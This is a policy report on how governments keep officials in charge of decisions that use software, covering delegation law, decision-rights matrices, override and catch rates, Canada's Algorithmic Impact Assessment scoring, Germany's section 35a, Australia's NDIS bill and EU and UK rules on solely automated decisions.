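# Who decides when government uses AI: decision-rights matrices and tests of human override

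## What it means for an official to stay in charge of a decision

An administrative decision is one that a public body makes under legal powers and that affects a person's rights, privileges or interests. The definition in the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* adds that the decision must come from an authorised official acting under a statute or an order of the Crown. Examples in the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* include assessing an application for a benefit or a permit, judging whether someone may enter the country, hiring a public servant, approving a drug for sale, and opening an investigation into a person's conduct. Research and programme evaluation fall outside the definition because they do not change anyone's legal position.

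Public bodies now use software in many of these decisions and usually promise that an official remains in charge. How much that promise means depends on who holds the legal power and what happens when the official disagrees with the software.

### How legal power reaches an official

When a parliament creates a power to decide, it gives that power to a particular person, such as a minister or the head of a department. By default, that person must use it personally. Nobody can personally decide a million tax assessments, so the law allows the holder to pass the work down. The Australian Government Solicitor's *Legal briefing* (2022) explains how.

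One way is delegation, in which the holder of a power signs a written instrument. The instrument usually names a grade or position rather than an individual, and whoever occupies it becomes a delegate. Legally, the delegate's decisions are their own. The minister or department head keeps the power too and may issue guidelines, but may not tell the delegate how to decide a case unless parliament has allowed it.

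The other way is the *Carltona* principle, named after an English court case. The official acts as the minister's alter ego, and the decision counts in law as the minister's. The English High Court restated the principle in *Forsey, R (on the application of) v The Northern Derbyshire Magistrates' Court*, with the condition that the official must be suitably qualified. However, a power with drastic consequences for an individual may need the holder's personal attention.

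Delegates must use their own judgement. If a department head cannot order a delegate to refuse a claim, the department probably cannot make the delegate follow a software-generated score either, unless legislation makes the score binding. For software to take the decision itself, Australian practice requires express authority in the statute. The Office of Parliamentary Counsel's *Instructor Guidance Note—Automated decision making* (2026), which helps agencies prepare bills, also tells them to nominate a person, by position, with ultimate responsibility. The law then typically treats the software's decision as that person's decision. The nominee is usually a minister or a department head, so a named person can be fully responsible in law for thousands of decisions without having looked at any of them.

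### Rules and discretion

Some decisions only require an official to apply a fixed rule. If the regulations restrict a programme to people aged 18 or over, a computer can check the date of birth, because the check requires no judgement. Other decisions involve discretion, which means the law lets the official weigh the circumstances. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automated Decision-making* (2025), a guide for Australian agencies, describes the wording that signals discretion: the official "may" do something, or must judge whether a person is "fit and proper" or whether a step is in the public interest. In these decisions, the official still has to decide how much weight to give each fact after the facts are established.

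A single benefit claim can contain both kinds of question, such as a fixed income limit and a test of whether the claimant has made reasonable efforts to find work, so an agency has to map the decision step by step before automating any of it. Australia's Administrative Review Council advised in 2004 that software should generally make only decisions that involve no discretion. Courts have not settled whether an official must exercise every discretion personally, and the Commonwealth Ombudsman tells agencies to get independent legal advice before automating a discretionary decision.

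### Where software enters

Software can enter a decision in four ways, and each leaves the official with something different to check.

- It gathers facts, for example by matching an applicant against records in another database. The official has to notice when a record is out of date or belongs to someone else.
- It scores or classifies the case, such as by estimating the probability of fraud. The official needs to know what the score measures and what it leaves out.
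- It recommends a result, which the official can accept or reject.
- It decides, and often no person looks at the case unless somebody complains.

Canada's directive covers all four, including cases where an officer takes the final decision. This breadth is sensible because an early step can settle the outcome. One of the Government of Canada's examples is a tool that screens résumés and passes the best candidates on to interview. An official chooses who gets the job, but any candidate the tool screens out has already been rejected.

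Santoro (2026), in *Where is Accountability When Governments Deploy AI?*, uses the term "oversight fallacy" for the general mistake of having officials review a system's outputs after somebody else has already chosen its objectives, data and performance measures. The essay is an opinion piece, and its main example is an invented city with a highly autonomous management system. The résumé tool shows that the problem also arises with much simpler software.

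In the rest of this report, the system output is the score, classification or recommendation that the software produces for a case. The reviewer is the official who sees that output and may accept or change it. An override occurs when the reviewer chooses a different result.

### Decision rights and the matrix

The term "decision right" comes from the study of organisations. *Specific and General Knowledge, and Organizational Structure* (Jensen and Meckling, 1992) defines it as "the right to decide on and to take an action". In public administration, this means the authority to take, change, block, review or reverse a particular decision. Jensen and Meckling argue that some knowledge is hard to pass on, so there are gains from giving the decision to whoever already has that knowledge. A caseworker who has visited a family knows things that no form records, which is a reasonable argument for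 letting the caseworker depart from a score. Jensen and Meckling also argue that people may use their decision rights badly, so an organisation has to measure what they do.

*Separation of Ownership and Control* (Fama and Jensen, 1983) splits a decision into four steps: proposing it, approving it, carrying it out and monitoring the result. Large organisations tend to separate proposing and carrying out from approving and monitoring, so that no one person controls a decision from start to finish. The paper analyses private organisations, where managers may act against the interests of those who bear the financial risk. The separation of steps applies well enough to government, though the people at risk there are usually the applicants.

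Governments have long used tables to record which officials may use which powers. The Government of Canada's *2019 Minister's Transition Book 1* (2019) describes one department's delegation instrument, which consists of 16 matrices in five schedules. The matrices show the level of position that may use each authority. The Canada Border Services Agency's *Designations of Officers and Delegations of Authority* has a schedule that lists numbered items and the powers or duties for each.

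A decision-rights matrix extends this kind of table to decisions that involve software. It has a row for each step of the decision, and columns for the officials or software that may take, change, stop and review that step. If Santoro is right about upstream choices, setting the cut-off above which a score triggers an investigation should also have a row, with the responsible official's position written in it.

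### Three questions about an override

A matrix records what is supposed to happen. To find out whether an override amounts to anything, one has to ask:

1. May the reviewer change the result?
2. Does the change reach the person affected?
3. Is the changed result better?

Whether an official can change a result depends on software design as well as law. A statute can allow officials to use their judgement while the software has no way for them to enter a different answer. In Australia's aged-care assessments, assessors could not override the results an algorithm produced.

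Even when an official changes a result, the change may not reach the person it concerns. Jensen and Meckling say that a person has power when their decision "will be operative". A reviewer might record a disagreement that a supervisor then cancels, or correct a score after the payment system has used it. Checking whether changes take effect means following individual cases through to the payment, the release from custody or the home visit.

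Judging whether a reviewer's change improved the result requires a standard of correctness. If the decision applies a fixed rule, a second official can work out the right answer. If it depends on a prediction, later events may help show whether the prediction was right. Discretionary decisions are harder to judge because two different results can both be lawful. An evaluator may only be able to check whether the reviewer considered the relevant facts and treated similar people alike.

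Three rates put numbers on reviewers' behaviour. In the notation below, P means probability and the vertical bar means "given that".

- The override rate is the share of all cases in which the reviewer departs from the system output: P(override).
- The catch rate is the share of wrong outputs that reviewers override: P(override | output wrong).
- The false override rate is the share of correct outputs that reviewers override: P(override | output correct).

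*Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, treats monitoring as a signal detection task, in which a person searches for cues that something is wrong. In signal detection terms, the catch rate is a hit rate and the false override rate is a false alarm rate. In this framework, a poor interface or too little time can hide the cue, and then even a diligent reviewer will miss the error.

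An agency can calculate its override rate from ordinary case records. The other two rates require someone to establish which outputs were wrong. The three are connected:

P(override) = P(output wrong) × catch rate + P(output correct) × false override rate

So the same override rate can come from sharp reviewers correcting a bad system or from poor reviewers spoiling a good one. Where only two results are possible, such as grant or refuse, review reduces the number of errors only if

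P(output wrong) × catch rate > P(output correct) × false override rate

This condition gets harder to meet as the software improves, because correct outputs then far outnumber wrong ones, and even a slight tendency to override correct outputs can cancel out the benefit of catching many wrong ones. The inequality treats all errors as equally bad, though they rarely are. When there are more than two possible results, a reviewer can also catch a wrong output and replace it with another wrong answer.

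### Green's survey of 41 policies

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Ben Green, 2022) was an early statement of the problem for government as a whole. Green collected 41 documents on how people should oversee public-sector algorithms: 23 laws or bills, eight pieces of official guidance, and ten documents about risk scores in US criminal justice and child protection. Green found them by searching recent legislation, academic literature and news, so the counts are not a complete census. Green then sorted the documents by their central principle.

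Twenty laws restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, following the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation. Green objects that this restriction seldom applies, because most high-stakes public decisions already involve a person, and that an agency can escape it by adding a token reviewer. Twelve of these laws also give people a right to human intervention afterwards, which puts the burden of requesting it on someone the decision may already have harmed.

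Fourteen documents stress human discretion. Allegheny County in Pennsylvania, for example, defends the risk score on its child-protection hotline by pointing out that supervisors have full discretion over which calls to screen in. Green answers with empirical evidence that people are prone to automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output even when other information shows it to be wrong, and that when they do depart from an output, they often reject one they should have followed.

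The remaining seven require human input to be "meaningful". None defines the word precisely, but together they suggest that reviewers should be able to disagree with the system, understand how it works and consider all the relevant information. Green replies that officials in most high-stakes settings can already disagree, and that this has not led to better results. Explanations can increase people's trust in outputs that are wrong, and training reduces automation bias without removing it.

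Green also argues that these policies do harm by giving false assurance. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges use COMPAS, a score of the likelihood of rearrest, in sentencing as long as they kept their discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence, reasoning that the trial court would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that this is circular. If the score may not change any sentence, there is no reason to use it, and if it does change sentences, the court should have asked whether it was good enough for that.

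Blame also tends to fall on people lower in the hierarchy. After Detroit police arrested a man on a false facial recognition match, the technology companies and the police chief faulted the investigators. But police leaders, not the investigators, had chosen to use the system, and the chief had admitted that it was wrong 96% of the time.

Green proposes two stages of institutional oversight, the first of which requires an agency to justify in writing why it should use an algorithm. Some uses would be off limits however accurate the algorithm. For the rest, the agency weighs how much discretion the decision needs against how trustworthy the algorithm is. The algorithm should play the main role only if it is trustworthy and the decision needs little discretion. The agency should not use an untrustworthy algorithm for decisions that need a lot of discretion. In the mixed cases, people decide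 by default, and the agency adds an algorithm only where rigorous research shows that it helps. If people are to oversee the algorithm, the agency must test how well they perform together before launch, ideally with laypeople and then with practitioners, and keep monitoring afterward.

In the second stage, the public or a democratically accountable body reviews the justification, and the agency may not use the algorithm without approval. Green's model at the local level is Cambridge, Massachusetts, where city departments need the council's consent before they use surveillance technology.

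Green's proposal that agencies check whether human review works before relying on it is more persuasive than the broadest version of his diagnosis, that reviewers cannot oversee algorithms effectively. Some of the evidence comes from experiments with laypeople, and Green calls the upper limit of human oversight an open empirical question. Asking reviewers to form a preliminary view before they see the output, for instance, can improve results. But agencies should check their reviewers' performance even if effective oversight is possible.

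One reply to Green's criticism is that removing people also has costs, and Green agrees that simply removing them is not a solution. The Office of Parliamentary Counsel warns that automation can produce many inaccurate decisions quickly, and can apply predetermined criteria inflexibly where the law requires judgement on the individual case. People do sometimes catch the errors. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) points to operators who identified mistakes by automated systems, although it also finds that training and confidence scores help only inconsistently. In an Allegheny County evaluation that Green cites, staff overrode many of the tool's errors. The cases from eight countries, from Polish employment offices to American bail courts, test both views.

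## Canada's directive: scoring a system to decide whether a person must take the final decision

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making requires federal departments to complete a questionnaire, the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, about software that helps make decisions. The answers produce a score, which places the software in one of four impact levels. At the two highest levels, a person must take the final decision.

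The directive took effect in April 2019. According to the Government of Canada's guide to its scope, it binds about 97 federal institutions and applies to any system that a department developed, bought or significantly modified after April 2020. The Canada Revenue Agency is exempt under its founding statute. A separate policy excludes national security systems, although the government asks departments to follow as much of the directive as they safely can.

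The responsible official is normally a senior civil servant, the assistant deputy minister in charge of the programme. The department completes the assessment when design begins and again just before launch, and publishes the second version on a government website. It must also review the assessment on a schedule and whenever the system's functions or scope change.

### From answers to a level

The May 2026 version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* has 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points.

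| Area | Questions | Maximum points | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project: reasons for automating, people served | 10 | 22 | 13% |
| System: capabilities, who built it | 9 | 17 | 10% |
| Algorithm: whether the department can explain its outputs | 9 | 15 | 9% |
| Decision: the kind of administrative decision | 1 | 8 | 5% |
| Impact: effects on rights, health and income, and how long they last | 20 | 52 | 31% |
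| Data: personal information, sources, security classification | 16 | 55 | 33% |

The total is the raw impact score. Another 41 questions, worth up to 77 points, cover what the department is doing to manage the risks. Four are about consultation (10 points), and 37 are about data quality, procedural fairness and privacy (67 points).

Mitigation points do not come off the raw score one by one. A department that earns less than 80% of them gets no reduction at all, and one that earns 80% or more gets 15% off. Since 80% of 77 is 61.6, the rule is:

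- current score = raw score, if the mitigation score is below 61.6
- current score = 0.85 × raw score, if the mitigation score is 61.6 or more

The current score, as a percentage of 169, determines the level. The last two columns below follow the 2023 text of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's directive.

| Level | Score | Impact | Who takes the final decision | Who approves the system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
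| I | 0–25% | Little to none | Software may | No special approval |
| II | 26–50% | Moderate | Software may | No special approval |
| III | 51–75% | High | A person | The department's deputy head |
| IV | 76–100% | Very high | A person | The Treasury Board, a committee of ministers |

At Levels III and IV, the 2023 text also requires "specific human intervention points" earlier in the process, so having a person approve the final decision is not enough.

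The questions about the decision and its impact carry 60 points, or 36% of the total. A system with the worst possible answers to all of them would be in Level II if it scored nothing elsewhere. Any real system would score something on its data or design, but this one would need about 25 more points from those other areas before a person had to take the decision. The questionnaire measures the general risk of an automation project, which is related to how much a decision needs a person's judgement but is not the same thing.

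The Secretariat's page gives the maximum score for each area without explaining why, for example, data should count for more than impact. *The Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) in the AI Act* (2024) makes a similar criticism of an assessment model that also scores raw impact and mitigation. It says that the scoring ranges are unexplained, some scores seem contradictory, and it is unclear how the two scores combine.

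### How safeguards can remove the person

Suppose a system has a raw score of 92. That is 54% of 169, so the system falls in Level III and a person must take the final decision. If the department has at least 62 mitigation points, the score drops to 0.85 × 92 = 78.2. That is 46% of 169, so the system falls in Level II and the software may decide alone.

At 61 mitigation points the same system would have stayed in Level III. For any raw score from 86 to 99, one point, perhaps for a privacy measure, therefore determines whether a person has to look at the case. The same point moves a system with a raw score between 128 and 149 from Level IV to Level III, where a person must still decide but the system no longer needs ministers' approval.

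The deduction has some merit, because better data leaves fewer wrong outputs for reviewers to correct, and an agency with excellent data may gain little from having an official check every case. But the mitigation questions also give points for privacy measures and consultation, which can be worthwhile without making any output more accurate. They give points for a good appeals process too, which helps people only after they have received a wrong decision. Level III is supposed to contain decisions whose effects are hard to reverse, so an appeals process is a poor reason for taking a system out of that level.

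A department could even earn the deduction without consulting anyone, because the other mitigation questions carry 67 points and it needs only 62.

The Secretariat's page adds that a system's level changes only through a new assessment, even if the department has carried out the safeguards required at that level. This prevents a department from quietly downgrading its own system, but a department that has added safeguards can fill in the form again, pass the 80% threshold and no longer be required to have a person make the final decision.

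The instruction on unknown answers is harder to defend. A department that does not know an answer must choose the option with the lowest score. This is cautious for mitigation questions, since the department gets no credit for a safeguard it cannot confirm, but for risk questions it can understate the risk. If the department in the example could not yet answer questions that would have added 8 points, it would enter 84 instead of 92. A score of 84 is just under 50%, which puts the system in Level II before any deduction.

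A department completes its first assessment and plans its safeguards at the start of a project, when many answers will be unknown. The second assessment should correct the score, but by then the department may have built a process without a person in it. Some answers may stay unknown, such as how a supplier's product performs for people with a particular disability. It would be safer to give unknown risks the highest score and unknown safeguards the lowest, which would also give departments a reason to find the answers.

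### The duty to record overrides

The 2023 directive required departments to document their systems' decisions, but it did not specifically require them to record when officials overrode those decisions. In November 2024 the Government of Canada proposed such a requirement in *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024). A new subsection, 6.3.3, would require departments to document complaints, unexpected impacts and "human overrides of the decision or assessment made by the system". Departments would have to use these records to identify and correct problems.

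The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *4th review of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), the slide presentation for the consultation, lists this among protections for people with disabilities and describes it as a requirement to document system failures. But an override does not necessarily mean the system failed, because reviewers also override correct outputs. A department that treats every override as a software fault could adjust the software to match its reviewers' mistakes. The draft does not require anyone to identify which outputs were wrong, so the records alone would not show what share of wrong outputs reviewers catch.

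The draft also reworded the appendix listing each level's requirements. At Levels I and II, the software could still decide without direct human involvement, but people would carry out quality assurance and could override its decisions. The Secretariat said this was to make clear that people are still involved even when the system decides. At Levels III and IV, a person would still take the final decision, and people would also review the system's decisions or recommendations for "accuracy and appropriateness" and could override them.

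At the lower levels, a right to override is of little use if no official sees the case. The slides proposed notifying staff when a system produced undesirable outputs. The accompanying draft text left this out, so an official would find a bad decision only through a quality check or a complaint.

The government amended the directive on 24 June 2025, after this review. The Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government* summarises the changes as more transparency, stronger accountability for senior officials, and better testing and monitoring, and does not mention overrides. The May 2026 assessment tool gives further clues because it cites the amended directive by subsection. These citations match several of the draft's changes, including a duty to approve the assessment as well as complete it. They also show two more subsections than in 2023 between the one on monitoring and the one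 on effects on different population groups. The draft would have added only one there, the duty on overrides.

The override duty was probably adopted, but the final text differs from the draft, so the draft can't be relied on for exactly what departments must now record. The central rule seems more likely to still apply. The 2026 tool still describes human involvement as increasing with the impact level, and *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), published in November, states that a person must take the final decision at the two highest levels, although it cites the 2023 version. *SCITUS* (2026), a proposed framework for managing AI risk in Canada, gives 24 June 2026 as the date by which existing systems had to comply.

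### Visas and employment insurance

The best-documented example is the system that handles visitor visa applications from outside Canada. Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada, the immigration department, extended it to all such applications in January 2022. Das, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Is This Not Enough?*, analysed the department's published assessment, which puts the system at Level II.

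The system sorts applications by complexity and approves eligibility for some routine ones. An officer then checks whether the applicant is admissible to Canada and takes the final decision. The Government of Canada's *Uses of technology across the department* describes the same sequence. The software cannot refuse anyone and, according to IRCC (2022), never recommends refusal.

This is a sensible division of labour, because if the software fails to approve a good application, an officer looks at it in the usual way and the applicant loses only some time. Level II allowed the department to let the software take final decisions, but the department chose to keep them with officers.

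According to the assessment, officers do not see the sorting rules or the system's analysis. This protects them from automation bias, because they cannot defer to a score they have not seen. It also limits what they can correct. Officers may reopen a finding of eligibility if they come across information that affects it, but at that stage they are checking admissibility instead. The department reports that it logs overrides. A low count could mean that the automatic approvals are good, or that officers rarely have cause to look at them again.

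The assessment also rates the system's effect on individuals' rights and freedoms as little to none, partly because the system automates only favourable findings. Das and colleagues compared this with Reddit posts by visa applicants, some of whom described waits and refusals that affected a job offer or a parent's visit for a birth. The posts are not a representative sample and cannot show whether the sorting software caused any particular delay. They do show why sorting is worth assessing separately from approval, because the order in which officers deal with applications can matter to an applicant even if the application is approved.

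Another problem is that a tool with a lower raw score can be assigned a higher level. This happened with two tools that help staff decide which claims to recalculate for Employment Insurance, the federal benefit for people who lose their jobs. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* for the first, a workload tool, list a raw score of 30 and Level I, which requires no direct human involvement. The *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* for the second, a backlog tool, list a raw score of 27 and Level II.

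The department most likely completed different versions of the questionnaire. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* once had 51 risk questions and a maximum of 126 points. A score of 30 is 24% of that maximum, which falls in Level I. A score of 27 reaches Level II only if the maximum is below 108. On today's maximum of 169, both tools would be in Level I. *AI Governance on the Ground* (Kaye, 2024) also describes how the process has changed over the years. Revising a questionnaire is reasonable, but a published score is hard to interpret without the maximum that applied at the time, and similar tools can carry different obligations depending on when a department completed the form. In this case, only the backlog tool needed an outside expert's review.

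### What the public register leaves out

Outsiders can use published assessments to find out who decides. They can also use the federal AI register, which the government released in November 2025. In *Bureaucratic Silences*, Das, Tessono and colleagues (2026) coded how each of the register's 409 entries, from 42 departments and agencies, described the software, the administrative process around it and the part left to human judgement.

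The register's fields include a system's name, description, users, status, capabilities, data sources, results and supplier. None of the fields the paper lists records human overrides. The register shows that 86% of the systems are for government employees, but not how often those employees disagree with the systems or whether they can. Any information about review would be in the free-text descriptions, which give little detail on it.

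One of the paper's examples is a border agency tool called Fuzzy Search, which flags high-risk travellers and goods. It draws on 28 banks of personal information, more than any other system in the register. The entry has almost nothing on how officers review the flags, so it is unclear whether officers may ignore a flag and decide for themselves, or whether a flag triggers compulsory screening.

Das and colleagues studied what the register discloses and did not observe officials at work, so a missing field does not mean that a department keeps no records. For example, the immigration department keeps an override log, but according to its assessment, many of the supporting documents are not public. Some gaps also come from how the government built the register. The OECD describes it as an early version that the government assembled from existing sources, including impact assessments and answers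 to parliamentary questions. A later version could ask each department whether reviewers can override the system, how often they do, and how many cases they see.

The paper also cites a finding that only 4% of 303 automated tools had a published government assessment. This suggests that the public can examine the scoring for only a small share of the tools in use, but it is not a compliance rate, because the directive does not apply to every tool.

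### One score for a decision with several steps

The main objection to Canada's method is that it gives a whole system one score, although the need for a person varies from step to step. In the visa system, sorting applications, approving eligibility, checking admissibility and refusing a visa have different consequences but share one level. A department can also satisfy the rule on final decisions while software determines the outcome for many people earlier in the process, as with the résumé-screening tool. The requirement for intervention points should help, but it applies only at Levels III and IV and lets the department choose where the points go.

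The rule can also require too much. If a system is in Level III because wrongful refusals would do serious harm, a person must take the final decision on straightforward approvals as well. Confirming approvals that nobody disputes leaves officials less time for the refusals.

The United States has tried listing uses of AI instead of scoring them. In April 2025 the Office of Management and Budget, which directs how federal agencies are run, issued memorandum M-25-21. It treats a use as "high-impact" when the output is a principal basis for a decision with a legal or similarly significant effect on rights or safety. It also lists purposes that agencies must presume to be high-impact, such as deciding requests for important federal benefits and services, though an agency can rebut the presumption for a particular use. High-impact uses need testing before launch, an impact assessment, human oversight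 and a route of appeal. One advantage of a list is that an agency cannot remove a benefit decision from it by earning points for good privacy paperwork. But the list separates the steps of a decision no better than Canada's score does, and a general requirement for human oversight is vaguer than a rule that a person must take the final decision.

Canada's score makes assessments more consistent, because every department answers the same questions and cannot simply declare its own system harmless. A named official is accountable for the result, and anyone can read a published assessment and dispute it, as Das and colleagues did with the immigration department's claim of little or no impact on rights. If each department instead mapped its own decisions and judged where a person was needed, the maps would fit their programmes better but would be hard to compare, and a department short of staff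 would have a clear incentive to conclude that few steps needed a person.

The Employment Insurance scores show that this consistency is imperfect, but it is worth keeping for questions about a system as a whole, such as how much outside review it needs and how senior the approving official should be. The 15% deduction should not determine whether a person takes the final decision, because the safeguards that earn it may be irrelevant to that step. A department can answer that question only by examining the decision step by step, as in the matrix for Australia's aged-care assessments later in this report.

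## Laws that say when a person must decide: the United Kingdom, the European Union and Germany

Canada uses a points score to set impact levels, while Germany, the European Union and the United Kingdom set their tests in legislation. Under section 35a of Germany's Administrative Procedure Act, whether a person must decide depends on the kind of judgement the decision requires. Under EU and UK data protection law, it depends on how seriously the decision affects someone and whether a person had a real part in making it.

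### Germany: no full automation of discretion

Section 35a has been in force since 2017. It lets an authority issue a decision entirely by automatic means if a legal provision permits this and the decision involves neither discretion nor a margin of assessment.

German lawyers use those two terms for different parts of a rule. A typical rule has the form "if condition A is met, the authority does B". Discretion (*Ermessen*) means that once A is met, the authority may still choose whether to act, or how. A margin of assessment (*Beurteilungsspielraum*) applies when the authority judges whether A is met, and the courts will correct that judgement only for a limited set of faults, such as relying on wrong facts. The usual example of such a margin is the marking of a state examination.

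An agency can apply this test by reading the statute that provides for the decision, before it buys any software. Unlike in Canada, good privacy measures or a consultation cannot change the result.

The test in section 35a covers only full automation, so it does not apply if an official signs each decision, even if the official approves every system output unread. Some decisions that need judgement also fall outside it. German courts decide for themselves whether a trader is "reliable" enough to run a business, which means that in law the question has one right answer and the authority has no margin of assessment. A legislature could therefore let software answer it without breaching the wording of section 35a. Australia's Commonwealth Ombudsman, by contrast, treats the similar phrase "fit and proper" as a sign of discretion.

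Tax and social security, which produce a large share of all official decisions, have their own codes. A German tax office may assess a return fully automatically unless it has reason to have an official handle the case. The social security code has a similar rule and does not expressly exclude discretionary decisions. Officials or software must then identify the cases that need a person. The tax code requires risk-management systems to select a sufficient number of cases at random for officials to examine in full, and it lets officials select cases themselves.

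The Administrative Procedure Act also requires an authority that automates its decisions to consider any relevant facts a person supplies that the automatic process would miss. In practice, a comment in a free-text box has to reach somebody who can act on it.

Section 35a can also be too strict. It rules out automatic approval of a discretionary grant even if every official would approve it. Canada's immigration department, by contrast, lets software make favourable findings and leaves doubtful cases to officers. A German legislature that wants the same arrangement has to replace the discretion with a fixed rule or pass a special law.

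### Australia's bill to automate evaluative decisions

The Australian government has proposed almost the reverse. A bill introduced on 14 May 2026 would let software make decisions under the National Disability Insurance Scheme (NDIS), which pays for support for people with permanent and significant disability. The University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2026) points out that the bill expressly covers decisions involving "discretion" and "evaluative" judgement, which could include decisions about a person's support needs and access to funding.

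A central question in the scheme is whether a support is "reasonable and necessary". According to the Australian Government's *Final changes to the NDIS Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations)* (2026), the agency has to consider value for money, whether the support works, and what family and other informal carers can provide. The government's amendments would also require the agency to consider the risk that refusing a support would harm family relationships. Two careful officials could weigh these factors differently and both act lawfully.

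The Australian Government responds to concerns about automation by saying that the bill has safeguards. Its *Revised Explanatory Memorandum* (2026) refers to "protections and requirements" on how the agency automates decisions and processes. Consistency is also a reasonable argument for automation. The bill would require the agency to consider equity between participants with similar needs, and software gives the same answer whenever it receives the same inputs, which a large workforce of planners will not. But consistent answers are fair only if the inputs record what matters about each person's life, and that is hardest to ensure in these decisions.

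UTS objects that automating evaluative decisions is more dangerous because they have no single right answer. It also objects that the bill requires guidance on automation but does not specify in law what the guidance must contain, which leaves much to the minister or chief executive of the day. The Human Technology Institute (2026), part of the same university, raised the chief executive's power to substitute decisions in its submission to the Senate inquiry, along with what it called hidden limitations on internal and external review. Both affect human override. If the power to replace a wrong automated decision belongs to the head of the agency, it helps only when someone lower down finds the error and reports it.

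People with Disability Australia's *National Disability Insurance Scheme Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations) Bill* (2026) goes further and proposes an amendment to prohibit automated decision-making. A complete ban would also stop software from applying fixed rules, such as an age limit, which the German test would allow. A ban limited to discretionary and evaluative decisions would meet most of UTS's objection and still let software apply fixed rules.

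The Parliament of Australia's *Bills Digest No. 65, 2025-26* (2026) records that the bill went to a Senate committee the day it was introduced. The House of Representatives agreed to amendments on 1 July, and further amendments followed in the Senate on 18 August. The government's summary of the Senate amendments includes nothing on automation. Whether the bill has since become law is unconfirmed.

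Those amendments do show that the government can be precise about decision rights. They would let employees at the Executive Level 2 grade ban an unsafe provider from the scheme. They would also treat a request for reassessment as refused if the agency has not decided it within 90 days. The participant could then seek a review of that refusal, even though neither an official nor a computer had made it.

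### Article 22 and the SCHUFA judgment

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has a legal or similarly significant effect on them. This applies whether the decision follows fixed rules or involves discretion. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. For a public body, the relevant exception is nearly always authorisation by law, and that law must contain suitable safeguards.

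The restriction covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, which leaves it open to Green's objection that an agency can escape it by adding a token reviewer. The EU's Court of Justice partly closed this loophole on 7 December 2023 in a case about SCHUFA, Germany's main credit-scoring company.

A lender had refused a loan to an applicant, known in the case as OQ, after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. OQ asked SCHUFA what data it held and how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA disclosed the score and outlined its method in general terms, but withheld the weighting of the factors as a trade secret. It also argued that its customers made the decisions, not SCHUFA.

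The Court of Justice held that producing the score can itself be an automated decision if the organisation that receives the score "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. According to the German court that referred the case, a poor score led to refusal in almost all cases. The Court of Justice was also concerned about a gap in protection if only the lender's refusal counted as a decision. The applicant would then have to ask the lender for an explanation, and the lender did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

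The case was about a private contract, but Article 22 also binds public bodies, and the reasoning probably applies to them. For example, a tax authority might send fraud scores to a benefits office that stops payment in nearly every case with a high score. The tax authority may then be taking the automated decision, even though an official at the benefits office signs the letter.

The judgment doesn't specify how often an organisation must follow a score to count as drawing strongly on it. A low override rate is evidence of strong reliance but not proof, because the scores may have been right. The organisation would also need to know what else the officials looked at and whether they followed wrong scores as readily as correct ones.

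### The UK's Articles 22A to 22D

The United Kingdom kept the GDPR after leaving the EU and then amended it. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with four new articles, which came into force in February 2026.

| Article | What it does |
|---|---|
| 22A | Defines a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it, and as significant if it has a legal or similarly significant effect |
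| 22B | Restricts solely automated significant decisions that use sensitive data, such as data about health or ethnicity |
| 22C | Requires safeguards for all solely automated significant decisions: information, a chance to make representations, human intervention and a way to contest the decision |
| 22D | Lets the government make regulations on what counts as meaningful involvement or a significant effect, and on the safeguards |

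Under Article 22A, a decision now counts as solely automated even if an official reviewed it, unless the official's involvement was meaningful. Organisations must also consider how far the decision was reached through profiling.

At the same time, the Act made solely automated decisions much easier to take. Computer Weekly's *Regulating automated decision making in the Data Use and Access Bill*, written while Parliament was considering the bill, calls the change a material relaxation. Organisations would no longer need to rely on one of the three exceptions, and could automate decisions as long as they provided the safeguards.

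So the consequence of weak human review now depends on the kind of data used. A council might automate parking permits and have an official glance at each result. If that glance is not meaningful involvement, and losing a permit has a significant enough effect, the council must provide the Article 22C safeguards but may carry on. A department that decides disability benefits from medical records without meaningful human involvement needs either the person's explicit consent, or a substantial public interest and a decision that is necessary for a contract or required or authorised by law. Otherwise, the decision is unlawful.

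Data protection law doesn't give anyone the power to make the decision. If a statute gives a minister discretion, the rules on delegation and the *Carltona* principle still determine who may exercise it.

The power in Article 22D is open to criticism because ministers run many of the systems the definition covers. They could declare by regulation that a certain kind of review is meaningful, whatever the evidence about how well it works. Parliament must approve the regulations but cannot amend them.

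British courts may take the SCHUFA judgment into account but do not have to follow it, because it came after the UK had left the EU. It is therefore uncertain whether, in the UK, a score from one body can count as the decision when an official in another body acts on it.

### What the reviewer needs

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK regulator, published draft guidance on the new articles on 31 March 2026. The ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026) defines a solely automated decision as one without meaningful human involvement, and it has a new section on safeguards. It distinguishes human involvement, which comes before the decision and determines whether it is solely automated, from human intervention, which comes afterwards at the request of the person affected. An agency that offers a good human review on request has met one of the Article 22C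 duties, but the review does not change whether the original decision was solely automated.

In June 2026 the guidance was still a consultation draft, and the earlier version remained available pending a final one, so agencies should check which text is current. The ICO plans to use the guidance in preparing a statutory code of practice on AI and automated decisions.

The ICO's earlier guidance on AI and data protection describes the reviewer's job in more detail. Reviewers have to check a recommendation instead of applying it routinely. They need the authority and competence to reject it, and they have to weigh it against all available data and any other relevant factors.

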